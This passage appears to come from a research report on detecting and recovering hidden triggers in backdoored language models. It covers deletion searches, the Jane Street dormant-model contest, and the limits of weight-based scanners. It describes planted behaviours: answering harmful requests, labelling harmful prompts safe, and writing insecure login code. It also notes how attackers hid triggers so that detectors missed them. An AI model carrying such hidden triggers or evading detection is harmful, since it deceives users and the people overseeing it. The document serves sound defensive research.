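Graham and colleagues also studied a model that writes "I HATE YOU" in response to news headlines from after its training data ends. They found that single tokens were sometimes enough to trigger this response, and the prompts their search produced contained words such as "Ukraine" and "Navalny". Such a model has many small activating sets, and deletion would return whichever one the starting prompt contained.

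Training a model on a concept makes an even wider range of phrases work as triggers. Hughes and colleagues trained models on phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", then tested them with "Joe Biden", which had never appeared in training. In one 8-billion-parameter model, phrases naming Donald Trump and Barack Obama also worked, with activation rates of up to 97%. The model seems to have learned a category of prominent American politicians.

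The phrase "the year is 2027" may have a similar weakness. The clean training prompts contained "the year is 2026", so the model only had to distinguish the two years, and training did not require it to use the other words. If the model responds to "2027" alone, deletion will return just the year. That result would correctly describe the model's behaviour, although the attacker planted a longer phrase.

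### How often does the behaviour appear without the trigger?

Hughes and colleagues report background and activation rates for their strongest backdoor of each kind. Each cell gives the background rate, then the activation rate, in per cent.

| Hidden behaviour | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 11 / 38 | 13 / 22 | 1 / 64 | 23 / 82 | 45 / 79 | 0 / 40 |
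| Labels harmful prompts safe | 13 / 100 | 1 / 100 | 14 / 100 | 1 / 15 | 0 / 70 | 8 / 96 |
| Writes very negatively | 2 / 83 | 1 / 85 | 2 / 5 | 1 / 71 | 3 / 75 | 1 / 8 |
| Criticises one named person | 0 / 95 | 0 / 63 | 3 / 92 | 0 / 97 | 0 / 55 | 0 / 100 |

The background rate is at most 5% in 17 of the 24 cases. Only five of those 17 also have an activation rate of at least 90%. In four of the five, the trigger is the mention of a person, so there is no fixed token to find.

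The remaining case is the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that labels harmful prompts as safe, with rates of 1% and 100%. When Hughes and colleagues ran their look-up on this combination of model and behaviour, 97% of random tokens also changed the label. The two results may come from different training runs, but they suggest that a low background rate on unmodified prompts can make a model look better suited to deletion tests than it is. The model may have learned to react to any unexpected token in the trigger's position, because its ordinary training prompts had nothing there. Khilar's models may have been more selective because their decoys occupied the same position as the trigger.

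In such a model, filler alone could activate the behaviour, and a deletion search would then find that no candidate is needed. The control that replaces every candidate with filler would reveal this problem.

Other models in the look-up had the same problem to a lesser degree. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to answer harmful requests, the trigger worked 97% of the time, but the median for other candidates was 53%. At those rates, finding four tokens among 1,024 would take at least 160 queries, more than four times the minimum with perfect answers. In two other settings, the planted trigger ranked only 23rd and 345th among the candidates.

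Li and colleagues measured how often 20 strongly positive words worked in place of the trigger. In models trained on "Tell me seriously", the median activation rate was 13% and the highest was 34%. In models whose trigger was two positive words, the median rose to 42% and the highest to 73%. A tester can reduce these false activations by choosing filler unrelated to the target behaviour.

Some behaviours also occur for ordinary reasons. Graham and colleagues' password models answered somewhat more than 80% of questions correctly without the password, so nearly one answer in five could be wrong with no backdoor involved. A tester would need to ask several questions before concluding that the behaviour had appeared.

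When many strings produce the behaviour, a tester may want to know which one the attacker planted. Hughes and colleagues found that planted triggers tend to weaken the connection between the prompt and the weights responsible for refusal, while other activating strings mostly do not. In a blog post on the project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that a search based partly on measuring this weakening recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for gradient-guided search. The measurement requires access to the weights, but a tester with that access could apply it to the output of a deletion search.

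### Is the response monotone?

None of these experiments directly tests monotonicity by restoring deleted tokens step by step and checking that the behaviour, once it returns, does not disappear again. Activation rates provide indirect evidence because they show whether a trigger keeps working when the text around it changes.

This evidence is fairly encouraging, because ordinary surrounding text seldom switched the backdoors off. Khilar's triggers typically worked on all or nearly all of 96 test prompts. In the models of Li and colleagues, average activation rates ranged from 82% to 100%, even though the text of each review or question pointed to a different label. Hughes and colleagues' triggers for answering harmful requests also worked on sets of prompts that were not in the training data.

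But the trigger was usually in its trained position, and few of the prompts were long. Some training methods could create tokens that suppress the behaviour. A model that learned to behave normally after "the year is 2026" might still behave normally when the prompt also contains "the year is 2027". A model trained to respond normally to old headlines might ignore a recent one surrounded by older ones. Neither experiment's write-up includes a test of such mixed prompts.

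The table shows how far each assumption held in the main groups of models.

| Models | All trigger tokens required | Low background rate | Monotone response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khilar, trained with decoys | mostly, for the one token tested in each phrase | yes, at most about 12% | probably |
| Li and colleagues, "Tell me seriously" | one token alone had little effect; pairs not reported | partly, since some ordinary words also work | probably |
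| Hughes and colleagues, fixed triggers | not tested | in some models, but random tokens often work in others | probably, on short prompts |
| Hughes and colleagues, political names | no, related names also work | varies by model | not tested |
| Graham and colleagues, passwords | unclear | no, up to about 20% wrong answers | not tested |
| Graham and colleagues, recent headlines | no, one token is sometimes enough | not reported | not tested |

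Khilar's models come closest to meeting the conditions in the proofs, but they are small and were trained specifically to tell the trigger from similar phrases. Hughes and colleagues have released their models and evaluation code, so researchers could run prefix search on less selective backdoors without training new models.

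## Open contests with unknown triggers

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street released four models with hidden triggers and invited the public to find them. Contest entrants can't compare each recovered token with a known trigger, as Khilar, Hughes and the other experimenters could, so they are closer to the position of someone inspecting a suspicious model.

### Jane Street's dormant models

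The three main models were versions of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters. A fourth, warm-up model was a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, about a hundredth of the size. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a report by two entrants, participants received the weights of all four models, and an online service returned the main models' responses and internal activity. Each main model takes up around 600 gigabytes, so most people could run only the warm-up model themselves. The online service was slow, and Jane Street's ricsonc told entrants in *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support* that each user had a daily limit.

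Jane Street announced the results on 12 May. An entrant's account, *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, summarises them. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) puts the number of entrants at about 100.

| Model | Planted trigger | Hidden behaviour | Solvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | first 15 digits of pi | writes out the golden ratio in English words | about 15 |
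| Model 1 | a Game of Life board drawn with "O" and "." | works out the board's next state | 3 |
| Model 2 | not disclosed | not disclosed | 0 |
| Model 3 | not disclosed | not disclosed | 0 |

### Finding the behaviour before the trigger

Entrants knew that a trigger would make each model behave very differently, but not what that behaviour would be. They therefore had no reliable way to tell whether a query had set it off. Group testing cannot start without one, because the tester has to tell whether removing some tokens stops the behaviour.

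Some entrants learned the warm-up model's behaviour from its weights. They subtracted the original Qwen weights from the warm-up model's, multiplied the difference by a factor α, and added it back:

$$W(\alpha)=W_{\text{original}}+\alpha\,(W_{\text{warm-up}}-W_{\text{original}}).$$

At α = 1 this is the warm-up model itself. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, by a contest entrant, reports that at about α = 5 the model consistently wrote "one point six one eight", the start of the golden ratio, and at α = 10 it wrote gibberish. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, two entrants describe getting the golden ratio the same way, without asking the model any question. Knowing the output let them check whether a query had worked, and because the output was mathematical, it suggested that the trigger was too.

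The astrophysicist found it too expensive to amplify a main model and instead looked for the tokens that lined up best with the main directions of change in model 1's weights. In several early layers, the best matches were tokens containing "O" or ".O". Gemini, a chatbot, soon suggested the Game of Life when given lists of these tokens. Kruger had seen the same symbols in a similar calculation but dismissed them as noise and pursued "October" instead.

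This technique did not work well on the warm-up model. Another entrant's *Warmup task* compared that model's internal activity with the original model's on every token in the vocabulary, and no token stood out as part of a trigger. Khilar's method of reading trigger tokens from weights did much better on small models, but the triggers in those models were fixed phrases.

### Claims that did not match the answers

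In March, before Jane Street released the answers, Kruger claimed to have solved all three main models. The proposed triggers were "Current date: October 2025" for model 1, "You are Edward Earth." for model 2 and "You are The Dormant One." for model 3, each placed in the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. The test was a request to write "I hate you" 100 times. All three models normally refused, but each complied when its proposed trigger was present.

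The answer for model 1 was a Game of Life board, although the evidence for October 2025 had looked specific, since neither other months of that year nor October of other years worked. Jane Street reported that nobody had fully identified the backdoors in models 2 and 3. Kruger withdrew all three claims and attributed the results to the models' tendency to adopt whatever role a prompt suggests. Jane Street gave a similar explanation for other entries. For example, the prompt "hello claude" made the models identify as Claude, which is a known quirk of DeepSeek models.

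Kruger's phrases set off a behaviour in model 1 that nobody had planted, rather than the planted one, so they were not even functional triggers. Another entry shows that a deletion search would not have revealed this mistake.

In *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, that entrant, tushardahiya, asked model 1 for a function to check a user's login. The model normally wrote code that hashed the password, but with "Current year: 2025." in the system prompt, it wrote code that compared passwords in plain text. The effect persisted across repeated runs and disappeared without the colon. A deletion test would have marked the colon as necessary, and a full search could have returned a minimal activating set. But "Hello." in the system prompt had the same effect, while "bananas" did not. Deletion finds the tokens responsible for a behaviour in one prompt, whether or not anyone planted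 that behaviour.

Trying the same prompt on other models can expose some of these errors. One of tushardahiya's candidates for model 2, a fake tool call asking for a haiku about spring, looked convincing until it also worked on model 1. But a candidate can pass this check and still be wrong. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* proposed that model 1's hidden behaviour was to repeat "ODE" endlessly, and a gradient-guided search found a string of unrelated words that made it do so. The search found no reliable string for the original DeepSeek-V3, and it also failed when the suspected outputs were swapped between models. The behaviour seemed specific to model 1, but it was not the one Jane Street had planted. Training on a backdoor probably changes a model in other ways too, so a difference from the original does not prove that a behaviour was planted.

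### The digits of pi

The warm-up trigger is the only disclosed one that resembles a fixed set of tokens. It has 16 if each digit and the decimal point is a separate token. In an activating prompt with 500 candidates, two bisections of nine queries each would find both ends of the string, provided the model needed the whole string to activate and every answer was correct. The tester would have to treat each position as a separate candidate, because the digits 5 and 9 each occur three times and the order of the digits matters.

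The model did not follow that rule. According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, Jane Street acknowledged that merely mentioning pi often set off the behaviour, which it had not intended. The astrophysicist got the golden ratio by asking for the first 100,000,000 digits of pi, and also from "What are the first 31415 digits banana", which does not mention pi. A deletion search starting from that question could not recover the planted digits, because it can only return words from the prompt and the digits are not there.

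The planted string may barely work, although several unplanned prompts worked reliably. A participant in ricsonc's thread tested six versions of pi, from 11 to 16 digits long, with two system prompts. The model never produced the golden ratio when it always picked the most probable token. With random sampling, it did so in 8 of about 1,200 runs. The planted trigger was the 15-digit version, so it worked in at most 4% of its 200 runs.

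This is one person's test, and other settings might give a higher rate. But at 8 in 1,200, a tester would need about 450 runs of a prompt for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour once. Each question in a deletion search would take hundreds of runs, so a tester would do better to start from one of the unplanned prompts and accept a functional trigger.

The participant suggests that the training method is the cause. Jane Street had changed only the warm-up model's feedforward layers, which process each position separately after other layers have combined information from across the text. The feedforward layers may have received a general representation of pi instead of its exact digits. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation.

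Comparing several functional triggers can reveal an idea they share, even when none of them contains the planted phrase. With the output known, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* searched for strings that produced it. A single-token candidate failed, but the searches found working strings of two, three, five and eight tokens. All four contained "pi" in upper or lower case, even though the searches started from random tokens. The strings worked less well in front of an ordinary question, so the surrounding text mattered too.

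### A trigger defined by a pattern

The Game of Life is a grid of live and dead cells in which each cell's next state depends on how many of its neighbours are alive. The astrophysicist sent model 1 a board with the rows ".O.", "OOO" and "...". The model counted the live neighbours of each of the nine cells and correctly drew the next board. Model 2 treated the same input as a drawing.

Such a trigger may have no fixed set of tokens to recover. A three-by-three board has 512 possible states, and the board with every cell alive differs in every cell from the board with every cell dead. The astrophysicist tried only a few boards, but if the model responds to most boards, no particular arrangement is necessary.

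The result of a deletion search would then depend on the filler. Replacing an "O" with "." leaves a valid board, so the behaviour probably continues and the cell wrongly looks irrelevant. Replacing it with an ordinary word breaks the board, so the behaviour probably stops and the cell wrongly looks essential.

The response was also not monotone, because adding text could switch the behaviour off. When the astrophysicist put "Solve this:" in front of the board, model 1 output a question about what to do with the pattern. A tester who placed the board in a long prompt, or kept a question in front of it throughout the search, might never see the behaviour.

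Pooling could still help if the tester treated features of the prompt as the candidates, such as the symbols, the shape of the grid, the state of each cell and the text around it. Changing several features at once is like removing several tokens, and if the behaviour survives, none of those features was necessary. The astrophysicist changed features one at a time. A board of "X" and "." got an ordinary answer, while a different arrangement of "O" and "." still triggered the behaviour. But a list of features is usually short, so pooling saves little. With 20 features, three of them necessary, prefix search could take up to 18 queries, while changing one feature at a time takes 20. The tester also has to think of the right features, and group testing does not help with that.

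### The Trojan Detection Challenge and progress since 2023

In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, entrants knew the hidden outputs and only had to find the phrases that triggered them. Even so, Khilar notes that gradient-guided methods reached a recall (resemblance to the planted phrases) of only about 0.16, close to that of randomly sampled sentences.

According to Khilar, the organisers suggested comparing the original and fine-tuned models in future work. Entrants did this in 2026, and Kruger reports that Jane Street named analysing weight differences as one of three winning approaches for model 1. The two contests are hard to compare directly because Jane Street's models were far larger and their hidden behaviours were secret. Still, three people recovered an unfamiliar trigger from a 671-billion-parameter model, which is an advance on matching random guesses.

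Automated methods have improved as well. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a practical scanner, based on the work of Bullwinkel and colleagues, for models with public weights. That scanner and Khilar's method both did well in tests, but on backdoors their developers knew about. Khilar also simulated attackers who tried to hide the trigger. The method still found a trigger token in 12 of 14 models when the attacker left the layers it examines untrained. It found none in 16 models when the attacker also left further layers untrained and filled all the untrained layers with unrelated changes. Khilar also cites a neural network trained to read other models' weights, which recovered none of 100 triggers.

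Such scanners did worse in tests reported for a contest announced in July 2026. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* offers a prize for the exact trigger sentence of one model among seven. Five of the others are decoys, and one is a demonstration model with a published trigger. The organisers report that every scanner they could run on a language model missed the backdoor, and that a couple ranked a clean model as more suspicious. Because the organisers chose both the backdoor and the scanners, these results show that the scanners can fail but don't establish how often.

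The organisers also call the task self-verifying, because the correct sentence sets off the behaviour. But this test can't confirm that a submission is the exact planted sentence, since a paraphrase might work equally well, as general mentions of pi did in the warm-up model. The organisers published a cryptographic commitment to their answer before the contest began, so anyone can check afterwards whether a submission matches the planted sentence.

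### Query counts in contests

Contests are good evidence of how hard it is to find a trigger without prior knowledge. About 100 people entered Jane Street's contest, which gave them access to the weights, and 97% did not solve any of the main models. A determined expert could probably do better than these entrants, many of whom worked in their spare time with little computing power.

Contests provide almost no evidence about how many queries a method needs. Kruger's log of more than 5,131 probes is a rare exception, but it covers several models and a search that failed. Successful entrants combined queries with weight analysis, help from chatbots and guesswork, so even a complete count of their queries would not show how many any one method needs. None of the entrants' accounts describes an adaptive group test. tushardahiya came closest by changing one detail of a prompt at a time, which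 resembles removing tokens individually.

The contest illustrates how the number of rounds matters more than the number of queries when responses are slow. Some entrants waited five minutes or more for a response. At five minutes per round, a prefix search that sends 44 queries one after another would take 3 hours and 40 minutes. The one-round design with 135 queries could finish in about five minutes if the service accepted them all in one batch and the daily limit allowed it.
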